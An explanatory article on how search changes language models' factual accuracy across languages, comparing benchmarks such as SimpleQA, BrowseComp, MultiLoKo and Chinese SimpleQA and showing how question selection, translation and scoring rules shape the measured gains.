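# Factual accuracy with and without web search in different languages

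## Answering from memory and answering with search

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, or it can search the web first and use the results. Searching first is usually more accurate, but how much more accurate depends partly on the language of the question.

Take a question from SimpleQA, an English test of short factual questions: who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? The answer is Michio Sugeno. A user in Shanghai could put the same question in Chinese (2010年IEEE弗兰克·罗森布拉特奖的得主是谁?) and the answer would be the same man. Either user might have search switched on or off. That makes four attempts at one fact, each right or wrong, and over a few thousand such questions the four attempts become four percentages. Here is the layout, with invented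 figures:

| Question language | Closed-book accuracy | Search-enabled accuracy | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Chinese | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with no access to search or documents. Search-enabled accuracy is the share it answers correctly when it can retrieve web pages or documents. Search gain is search-enabled accuracy minus closed-book accuracy, in percentage points, for the same model and questions. Search gain can be negative. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Chinese browsing questions fell from 23.2% without search to 7.6% with it.

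*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 models on a closed-book test and a search test. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the closed-book test and 73.2% on the search test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%. The two tests have different questions, and the search questions are harder, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helps it.

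### What it means for a fact to be in the weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. No one enters facts into them, and an engineer couldn't look up a row for the Rosenblatt Award. Calling a fact "stored" means only that the model produces the right answer when given the question and nothing else. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) call this parametric factuality in *SimpleQA Verified*, where the parameters are the weights.

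Storage in this sense is a matter of degree. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the more often it gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. A single closed-book run will therefore include some correct answers that the model gives only one time in five, and miss others that it usually gives.

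A wrong answer also doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training text. Cheng and colleagues limited their closed-book test to questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, because they assumed that every developer trains on it. They also dropped any question that at least one of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had answered correctly. GPT-5 answered only 55.8% of the remaining questions correctly, though it had very probably been trained on the relevant page for most of the questions it got wrong.

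### One search or many

The simplest way to add search is single-step retrieval, the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system sends the question to a search engine and copies the top results into the model's input, and the model then answers once. A browsing agent is a model that searches repeatedly and opens pages, choosing each step based on what it has found so far.

The difference shows up on questions that require finding one fact before searching for another. Cheng and colleagues describe turning "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". A single search on the second wording may well return pages about Ono, but an agent can find out who her husband was and then search for him. On their search test, which contains many questions of this sort, models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. The top scorer,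 Gemini 3 Pro, reached 83.8% with an average of 3.4 searches, so searching more often doesn't guarantee a higher score.

All the models in that test used the same search engine, Brave, because results depend heavily on the tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested this directly by keeping the collection of documents fixed and changing the retriever, the component that picks out documents for a query. Better retrievers made the final answers more accurate and reduced the number of searches the agents needed. Search-enabled accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the search tool, and a report of it should name both.

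### SimpleQA: short questions with one answer

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented a test of whether models correctly answer 4,326 short, fact-seeking questions. The test uses only short questions because a long response may contain dozens of claims that each need checking, while a name or a date is either right or wrong.

Wei and colleagues had human annotators write each question with a link to a supporting page. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. They kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites. A third annotator later answered 1,000 of the questions, and Wei and colleagues estimate from the results that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty.

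While writing a question, the annotator also looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could continue only if at least one was wrong. The test therefore contains questions that models tend to miss from memory and that two people had each answered using the web. This selection lowers closed-book accuracy and raises search-enabled accuracy, so some of the search gain comes from how the questions were chosen. Cheng and colleagues went further in their search test by removing every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. That model's closed-book accuracy on the remaining questions must be close to zero, so nearly all of the 60.0% it scored with search would count as gain.

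In 2024, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. Haas and colleagues at Google later found the test repetitive (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and cut it to 1,000 cleaner questions, called SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on that version in September 2025, with 55.3% correct. They write that models with tools score nearly perfectly, and they advise using the test only to measure how well models answer from memory.

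Closed-book scores measured in 2026 with Epoch AI's new instruction are also not comparable with 2025 scores measured without it. The *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch, a research organisation that runs the test itself, records the change on August 27, 2026. Epoch now tells models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that a guess is worth more than an admission of ignorance. It has retired all the scores it measured without that instruction. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%.

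### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

Jason Wei and colleagues published BrowseComp in 2025 to test browsing agents. According to Zhou and colleagues, who copied the design for Chinese, the question writer starts with the answer, a short, definite fact, and works backwards to a question that combines several conditions, none of which gives the answer away. To take an invented example, a question could ask for the film whose director once taught mathematics, whose lead actor was born in a port town, and which lost money on release. Checking a candidate film takes a few minutes, but finding the right one may mean going through hundreds.

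BrowseComp's questions were selected to need more than one search, while SimpleQA's were selected because models get them wrong from memory. The leading models nonetheless score so high on BrowseComp that it no longer does much to separate them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These are a developer's own figures, each the best over all effort settings. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, got a roughly similar result in August 2026. In its run, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%, using Perplexity as the search provider and a budget of 25 search turns.

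OpenAI's table has no closed-book column for BrowseComp, so it can't show how much search improves accuracy. Assuming the missing scores are zero would be wrong, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% on the Chinese questions without web access.

Live search runs can't be repeated exactly because the search engine and the web both change, as *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, points out. *BrowseComp-Plus* addresses this by keeping the same kind of question but replacing the web with a fixed set of documents. The questions are still hard. In the *CAFE* experiments, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched the reference answer on 4.4% of them before training and 7.7% after.

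### Grades, F-score and calibration error

SimpleQA and most benchmarks based on it give each response one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades by asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

- **Correct**: the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect**: the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is Weghorst with an unsure mention of van Dijk added.
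- **Not attempted**: the response neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know".

Another language model does the grading. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with two.

Correct given attempted is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share correct and the share correct given attempted; a harmonic mean sits nearer the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. Suppose that of 100 questions a model gets 46 correct, does not attempt 27 and gets 27 wrong. (This is close to what He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese SimpleQA*, found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) It attempted 73, so correct given attempted is 46/73, or 63.0%. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, the F-score simplifies to

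F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n) = 92 / (92 + 54 + 27) = 92/173 = 53.2%.

The F-score is meant to reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, but it does so only weakly. Wei and colleagues show that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. In the worked example, any chance above about 27% is enough, because turning one "I don't know" into a guess changes the denominator from 173 to 174 and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. Their alternative is a fixed penalty for wrong answers. With 1 point for a correct answer and minus 9 for a wrong one, the same model averages (46 − 243)/100, or −1.97, compared with 0 if it had answered nothing.

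Declining to answer also distorts the search gain, because the gain is calculated from plain accuracy. A model that declines 82% of questions cannot score above 18% closed-book, even if its weights store the answers to the rest. If it answers freely once it has search results, part of the measured gain comes simply from attempting more questions. Something like this probably happens with GPT-5 mini, which declined 67.6% of the closed-book questions in the FACTS tests and 22.5% of the search questions, though the questions differed. Researchers measuring the gain should at least give the model the same instruction about guessing in both conditions and report the share of questions not attempted in each.

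Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The tester asks the model to state with each answer how likely it is to be right, sorts the answers into bands of stated confidence, and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and actual accuracy. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives 60 answers at 50% confidence and gets 45% right. The gaps are 30 and 5 points, so the calibration error is (40 × 30 + 60 × 5)/100, or 15 points. The models that Wei and colleagues tested consistently stated higher confidence than their accuracy justified.

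### One number from one language

The best-known English result comes from SimpleQA Verified, where accuracy was about 55% from memory for the best model and nearly 100% with tools, a gain of some 45 points. The gain is not this large on every English test. When Cheng and colleagues tried their two-hop questions on the Gemini models of the time, accuracy rose by 8 points, from 30% with search off to 38% with search on.

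Both figures also come from English questions whose answers are mostly on Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A Thai question about a local mourning custom has no such page in English, and perhaps none in Thai that a search engine ranks well. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from local sources in 11 languages and found that the gains from retrieval on obscure cultural facts were "limited and uneven". In Chinese, He and colleagues found that retrieval helped Qwen2.5-3B far more than the much larger GPT-4o, shrinking the F-score gap between them from 42.4 points to 9.3. The finding that search makes a model nearly perfect was not measured in Thai, so it may not hold for a product built for Thai speakers.

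## Choosing questions: translated or written in the language

Measuring the search gain for Thai speakers requires questions in Thai. A tester can translate them from an English set such as SimpleQA. This produces parallel questions, which are the same questions in several languages, with the same answers. Thai speakers can also write native questions. The author of a native question writes it in a language from sources in that language, without translating from English.

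Translated questions test the same facts in every language. If a model correctly names Michio Sugeno as an award's winner when asked in English but fails when asked in Thai, the award's obscurity can't be the reason, so a tester can subtract one language's score from the other's. The drawback is that a Thai translation of SimpleQA would still ask about Colombian municipalities, and would probably ask nothing about Thai mourning customs. Questions written in each language do cover local facts, but they differ between languages, so a lower score in Japanese than in Thai may only mean that the Japanese questions are harder.

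Translation can also introduce errors, even when people do it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined why models got problems wrong in some language versions of MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated by people. In a significant share of the failures, the translated problem contained an error. A mistranslated name in a factual question could also cause a failure that the tester would blame on the model.

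### The argument against translating browsing questions

Zhou and colleagues give three reasons for not translating BrowseComp into Chinese. Chinese and English differ in structure and idiom, so the translated questions read unnaturally and work badly as search queries. English questions lead to sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb, and the Chinese web either has no equivalent or organises the information very differently. Finally, a translated question can often be answered with one keyword search when it should have taken many searches.

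They did not test this argument by running a translated BrowseComp next to the native one, so the size of the problem is unknown. Their point about sources is still convincing, and it can be taken further than they take it. An agent can translate the Chinese question back into English and look the film up on IMDb. A good score would then show that the agent can use the English web, which the English test had already measured. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) avoided English seed questions in *HyperBrowseComp* for similar reasons. They wanted questions whose sources only a fluent speaker could find or navigate.

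The objection to native sets is that their scores can't be compared directly across languages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own questions, where the Thai and Portuguese sets lean towards easy items and the Japanese set has more on deep history and belief. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F-score was 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese, but it would be rash to conclude that the model knows Thailand better than Japan.

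A native browsing test also changes both the question language (the language the user asks in) and the evidence language (the language of the pages that contain the answer). In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that both are Chinese in BrowseComp-ZH, so either could cause a low score. They translate only the documents and leave the questions in English. This isolates the evidence language, but it keeps English-centred topics and replaces the live web with a fixed collection.

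### MultiLoKo: local and translated questions side by side

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, tested the same models on both kinds of question in 31 languages. For each language, they drew passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2021. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and Hupkes and Bogoychev discarded topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer. After a separate review, two more people answered each question, and the question was kept only if neither disputed the reference answer. This produced 500 questions per language, but most of the published findings use only 250 of them.

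Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those 30 languages into English. For Bengali this gives four sets:

| Source of the topics | Asked in English | Asked in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | native | translated |
| Bengali Wikipedia | translated | native |

The two sets in the Bengali column are both in Bengali but cover different topics. Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference between the two sets' scores the locality effect. The two sets in the Bengali row contain the same questions, one in Bengali and one in English, and the Bengali score minus the English score is the mother tongue effect. The questions in this row exist only in those two languages, so a tester can't ask them in Thai.

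The 11 models answered from memory, and an answer counted only if it matched a reference answer word for word after some tidying. These are the three best, with the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Average score | Best minus worst language | Average mother tongue effect | Average locality effect | Locality effect in single languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 | +6.1 | +0.4 | −21 to +15 |
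| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 | +3.1 | +0.4 | −22 to +14 |

On average it made almost no difference whether the questions were local or translated. In single languages it made a great deal. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. (The paper is inconsistent about the sign. One passage defines the locality effect as the translated score minus the local score, while the summary table and the chart use local minus translated, which is the reading adopted here.)

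Some of this movement is chance. With 250 questions and a score near 35%, the standard error is about 3 points for one score and about 4 for the difference between two scores. Even if the local and translated questions were equally hard, the largest difference among 30 languages would be around 9 points. The largest observed differences, 13 to 22 points, are too big to be chance alone, but a shift of 5 points in one language could easily be chance.

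The order of the languages from easiest to hardest also changes with the kind of question. Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages on each kind and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. That figure uses scores averaged over all 11 models. The correlation is lower for 8 of the individual models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.54) and Qwen2.5 72B (0.45). A developer choosing which language to improve next could easily pick a different one depending on the test.

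Most models did better on local questions in the local language than in English, even though they generally handle English better. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24 points in the table of mother tongue effects isn't a valid result, because the scoring program couldn't parse its English answers and it scored 4.8% on the native English questions. Other chat models also lost marks for format because their answers were matched word for word, so the absolute scores understate what the models knew.

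The scores are also old. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) ran newer models on the same data and reported transfer scores of 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transfer scores aren't the same as accuracy, and the study used only the questions from English sources, because only those exist in all the languages. It therefore doesn't show whether newer models have caught up on local facts.

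Hupkes and Bogoychev tested models without search, so their 22-point shift is in closed-book accuracy. How much the gain from search would shift is unknown. Every answer appears on a Wikipedia page, so search would probably find most of them, and the languages with the lowest closed-book scores would then show the largest gains.

### Telling hard questions from weak language skills

Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, ahead of many languages with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. Bengali ranked 26th, but rose to 4th when the models saw its questions in English. So the questions weren't especially hard, and the models' poor Bengali better explains the low score. Telling these two explanations apart took an English translation as well as the native questions, and the translation has to be good. Using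 Google Translate instead of human translation lowered every model's average by 0.4 to 5.8 points, and some models lost more than 20 points in a single language.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, turn the same idea into a formal method for 13 languages. They use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

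P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability in a given language on a given type of question, and b is the difficulty of the question, which they assume to be the same in the original and in translation. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in Polish and a 50% chance in English. The difference in ability is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or 0.41. On a question that is 2 units harder, the chances fall to 17% and 12%. The gap in accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 5, although the difference in ability is still 0.41. Raw accuracy gaps from an easy set and a hard set therefore aren't comparable.

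Zhang and colleagues measure the accuracy gap between the local language and English on local questions, then subtract the same gap on questions that need no local knowledge. The remainder should be the advantage of asking about local matters in the local language. The method's weak point is that it assumes translation leaves difficulty unchanged, so they had native speakers check each translated local question. All their questions are multiple-choice, and the method has not yet been shown to work on open answers or with search.

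### When the aim is only to rank models

A buyer choosing between two models may not care which language is hardest. Translated questions worked well for ranking models in Hupkes and Bogoychev's test, where the 11 models came out in the same order on local and translated questions. In the published numbers, subtracting each model's average locality effect from its average score doesn't change the order.

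This test is fairly forgiving, however, because the scores are averages over many languages and the models ranged widely, from 2.5% to 34.4%. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, looked at one language at a time. They ran 29 models on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and on machine translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

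Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional exams. At that level, the two tests agree on about 19 in 20 pairs of models. Agreement was lowest, at 0.51 or about three in four pairs, for SwedishFacts, which asks open questions about Swedish people and events. Local content doesn't always lead to low agreement, since a Norwegian quiz on culture and current affairs reached 0.85.

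Strong models tend to do well on everything, so agreement between translated and native scores may show only that some models are better than others. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for the model's size and its reading ability in the language. It explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on the Swedish exams but added nothing significant on SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice options, so the researchers can't tell whether its local content or its open format was responsible. The distinction hardly matters for someone building a SimpleQA for Sweden, because such a test would have both local content and an open format.

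### How the selection rule sets the search gain

Testers usually discard some questions, whether translated or written in the language, and the rule they use can predetermine how much accuracy the test shows models gaining from search.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. A model can answer 40% of them correctly from memory, and search finds the answers to 70%. Search is as likely to find an answer the model has memorized as one it hasn't. Suppose also that with search on, the model is right whenever it has memorized the answer or search finds it.

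| | Search finds the answer | Search misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 280 | 120 |
| Model doesn't know it | 420 | 180 |

On the unfiltered questions, the model gets 400 right from memory and 280 + 120 + 420 = 820 right with search, a gain of 42 points. If the tester removes every question the model knows, 600 remain. The model gets none of them right from memory and 420 right with search, so the gain is 70 points. If the tester instead removes every question that search finds, 300 remain, and the model gets the same 120 right with or without search. Removing a random half of the known questions gives a gain between 42 and 70 points.

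| Selection rule | Questions left | Closed-book accuracy | Search-enabled accuracy | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 40% | 82% | 42 points |
| Remove half of what the model knows | 800 | 25% | 77.5% | 52.5 points |
| Remove all that the model knows | 600 | 0% | 70% | 70 points |
| Remove all that search finds | 300 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The model, the search engine and the web are the same in every row. If an English test used the third rule and a Chinese test the fourth, the gains would be 70 and 0 points, and a reader might well conclude that search works poorly in Chinese.

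Real tests differ in this way. SimpleQA's questions were filtered against OpenAI models, which raises the gain from web search. Aji and colleagues tested seven models without internet access on 500 candidate questions and removed 77 that the models had answered correctly. They kept another 44 that only one model had answered correctly, so on those runs none of the seven could have scored above 44 out of the remaining 423, or about 10%.

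Zhou and colleagues filtered in the other direction. They rewrote questions whose answers appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google, and those that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both answer easily with web access. They had no matching rule for questions that a model could answer from memory. This lowers the search gain and probably helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 did worse with search than without. It can't be the whole reason, because the gain in the worked example never drops below zero as long as the model keeps every answer it knows. For the gain to be negative, search results must lead the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. If that happened for 30 of the 120 known questions in the last row, search-enabled accuracy would be 30% and the gain would be minus 10 points.

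Filtering against one model is also unfair to that model. Say models A and B each know 400 of the 1,000 answers, 300 of them in common, and the tester removes everything A knows. A now scores 0% closed-book and B scores 100 out of 600, or 16.7%, though they scored the same before the filtering. If A reaches 70% with search and B reaches 75%, A's gain is 70 points and B's is 58. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this kind of distortion in practice. The ranking of the tested models shifted, with large random variation, as the models used for filtering got stronger.

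### Checks before trusting a question set

The first thing to check is whether a person or a model wrote the questions. For one of the sets in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the questions and reference answers and translated them, and the researchers checked its work. A model may well tend to write questions it can already answer, which would raise its closed-book accuracy and leave less for search to add. If people wrote the questions, the next thing to check is whether the writers in each language aimed for the same difficulty. The Tagalog questions suggest that giving all writers the same instructions doesn't guarantee this.

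The sources of the questions affect accuracy both with and without search, which together determine the gain. A fact on Wikipedia is likely to be in the training data and easy to find, while one from a regional forum may be neither. The choice of page matters even within Wikipedia. Hupkes and Bogoychev put the questions from less visited pages in a separate half, where the models averaged 21%, compared with 24% on the rest.

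A good description of the filtering states how many candidate questions there were, how many were removed, which models and search engines were used, and whether the models had web access. If the model under test was also one of the filters, its score needs separate treatment. Better still, the testers can keep the rejected questions and also report the search gain on the full pool. This takes little extra work and would remove most of the problem in the worked example.

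The last thing to check is whether the answer also exists in English, because an agent that finds it there hasn't used the local web. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) uses a simple test: whether the Wikipedia entry behind the question has versions in other languages. The researchers treated entries with none as specific to their language. This test can miss answers that appear in an English newspaper report or in a sentence of a broader English article. Chen and colleagues looked for direct English evidence for the answers themselves and found it for 43 of their 913 non-English questions.

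## Testing short factual questions in Chinese

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, published Chinese SimpleQA in November 2024. The test has 3,000 short questions in Chinese, each with one answer, and uses the same three grades as SimpleQA. The questions count as native because they come from Chinese source texts, but a language model wrote them.

### From 10,000 questions to 3,000

To build the test, He and colleagues collected passages from sources such as Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and had GPT-4o turn them into questions with answers. Each answer had to be a single undisputed fact that would not change and that someone could have looked up by the end of 2023. They rule out asking what year the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne, for example, because he did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. They also rule out asking where a certain martial arts master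 came from, because the answer could be a city or a province.

GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions, and about 3,000 survived:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes questions and answers | | 10,000 |
| Remove questions that all four filter models answer correctly | 3,690 | 6,310 |
| Remove questions that break the rules or fail a check against search results | 2,840 | 3,470 |
| Human annotators review the rest | about 470 | about 3,000 |

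The four filter models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus. For the search check, a program collected results from Google and Bing, and GPT-4o judged whether they supported the answer. The researchers dropped any question whose search results conflicted. Two annotators then answered each remaining question using a search engine, each giving at least two supporting pages, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers kept a question only if the human answer matched the model's.

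In the peer-reviewed 2025 version of the paper, He and colleagues instead put the search check before the difficulty filter and list five filter models, with two small, weak ones in place of GLM-4-Plus. The numbers of questions removed are exactly the same in both versions, so the two accounts can hardly both be right. The choice of filter models matters because a question survives if any one of them misses it. Baichuan2-7B, one of the two small models, got only 12.5% of the finished test right, so a filter that includes it should let through many questions that strong models can answer.

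SimpleQA nominally had much the same rule, yet o1-preview scored 63.8% on the Chinese test, 21 points more than on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's human writers could presumably rework a question until a model failed, which would make its questions harder than those a program generates from encyclopedia passages.

The questions cover 99 subtopics under six headings, and only 323 of the 3,000 come under Chinese culture. The others are about engineering, natural science, society and the arts. One sample question given to GPT-4o is about the penalty shoot-out score in the 2022 World Cup final. A good overall score therefore shows mainly that a model can answer general knowledge questions in Chinese.

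GPT-4o also had too many roles in the test. It wrote the questions, helped filter them, answered them and graded the answers. Writing the questions probably raised its score and filtering them probably lowered it, but it's hard to say which effect was larger. The grading is less of a concern, because He and colleagues tried smaller models as graders and got highly consistent results.

### Scores from memory

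He and colleagues tested 41 models without search. All of them have since been superseded, so the levels are history, but the pattern across topics is still informative. These are six of the models:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | F-score, all questions | F-score, Chinese culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 63.8% | 12.2% | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | 61.9% | 10.3% | 65.3 | 61.8 |
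| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 59.3% | 1.4% | 59.7 | 39.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 58.7% | 7.4% | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| moonshot-v1-8k (Moonshot) | 48.7% | 5.4% | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 45.6% | 14.2% | 49.1 | 24.2 |

In the last two rows, Moonshot's model and GPT-4-turbo are almost level overall, but Moonshot's scores twice as high on Chinese culture. With 323 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 4 points, so this gap and the 16-point gap between Doubao and o1-preview are probably not due to chance. Not every Chinese developer's model does well on Chinese culture. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-72B has an F-score of 50.2 overall and 36.3 on that topic.

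o1-preview got 39.9% of the culture questions right, compared with 56.7% for Doubao. Its score was low partly because it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, twice its rate on the whole test. It was also wrong more often when it did answer, getting 53.5% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 68.0% for Doubao.

Which of these two models comes first depends on the mix of topics. On the 2,677 questions outside Chinese culture, o1-preview got about 66.7% right and Doubao 62.5%. If Chinese culture had made up a fifth of the test instead of a ninth, they would have tied. A buyer in China whose customers mostly ask about local matters would have done better with Doubao, even though o1-preview scored higher overall.

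### Why the order changed from English

He and colleagues also ranked 12 of the models on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA.

| Model | Rank in English | Rank in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1 | 1 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 12 | 2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen-Max | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 6 |
| Yi-Large | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 9 |
| o1-mini | 11 | 10 |
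| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 12 |

All four models from Chinese developers moved up. Of the eight American models, only o1-mini did, by one place. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.31, but it rises to 0.61 without Doubao.

The English and Chinese questions differ, so the change in rank could come from the language or the content. Doubao may know Chinese facts that the other models lack, or it may know the same facts and recall them better in Chinese. The culture scores suggest that gaps in the other models' knowledge are part of the reason. However, Doubao's F-scores are also between 64 and 70 outside Chinese culture and the arts, far better than its last place in English would suggest.

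The difficulty filter could also have affected the ranking. Neither o1-preview nor Doubao was used to filter the questions, but the first account of the filtering includes GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o, which placed third and fourth. Any disadvantage to those two is probably small, because a question was removed only if every filter model answered it correctly, and Doubao would have answered most of the removed questions correctly too.

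### Adding search

For the retrieval experiment, He and colleagues gave seven models search results from Google through LlamaIndex, an open-source program for feeding documents to a language model. They report F-scores:

| Model | Without search | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 | +22.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 57.4 | 81.2 | +23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 | +29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1 | 79.3 | +38.2 |
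| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 79.3 | +41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 | +47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 | +55.2 |

Models that were less accurate without search gained more from it, so the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. Every model with search beat GPT-4o without it. He and colleagues conclude that retrieval is "an effective shortcut" to factual accuracy.

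The conclusion is too broad, because the test used questions whose answers a search engine could find, and people's everyday questions aren't filtered this way. Two annotators had looked up every answer, and an automatic check had already removed questions for which Google and Bing results disagreed. Both that check and the experiment used LlamaIndex, so the experiment ran much the same search system on questions that had already passed through it.

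If search turned up nothing useful for 30% of a user's questions, and each model answered those only as well as it does from memory, the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B would be roughly 0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × 42.4, or about 19 points, twice the published gap of 9.3. Retrieval gains were in fact much more uneven on Chen and colleagues' obscure cultural questions.

The difficulty filter inflates the improvement as well. In the 2025 account, 7,160 questions passed the automatic checks, and the filter then removed 3,690 that GPT-4o and the other filter models all knew. If those had stayed in, GPT-4o would have answered about 80% correctly from memory. Assuming that search left those answers intact, it would have reached about 91% with search, a gain of 11 points instead of 22. (This treats the F-score with search as if it were accuracy, and ignores the small effect of the human review.)

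The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that once a search engine has found a page with the answer, a small model can extract it nearly as well as a large one, and differences in memory matter much less. This is useful for a company that wants to run a cheap model over a well-indexed collection of documents. The experiment provides little evidence about questions on which search fails. The published chart has only one score per model, so it can't show whether search made up for GPT-4o's weakness on Chinese culture.

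Even with search, GPT-4o fell 18 points short of a perfect score on questions that human annotators had answered using a search engine. The annotators could follow up on what they found, which single-step retrieval can't do. This difference may explain part of the shortfall, as may any wrong reference answers that the reviewers missed.

### Later scores on both tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran both tests on several models for *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The models date from May 2024 to January 2025, so these scores are also well behind the current state of the art. Each score is the share of questions the model answered correctly without search.

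| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9% | 68.0% | +43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.1% | 63.7% | +33.6 |
| o1-mini | 7.0% | 40.3% | +33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.4% | 55.4% | +27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 58.7% | +20.5 |

Every model did better on the Chinese test, including the American ones, which is good evidence that its questions are easier. GPT-4o's higher score in Chinese therefore doesn't show that it knows more in Chinese than in English. Comparing the models with each other is more useful. DeepSeek-V3 was 13 points behind GPT-4o in English but 9 points ahead in Chinese. Doubao had similarly overtaken GPT-4o a few months earlier.

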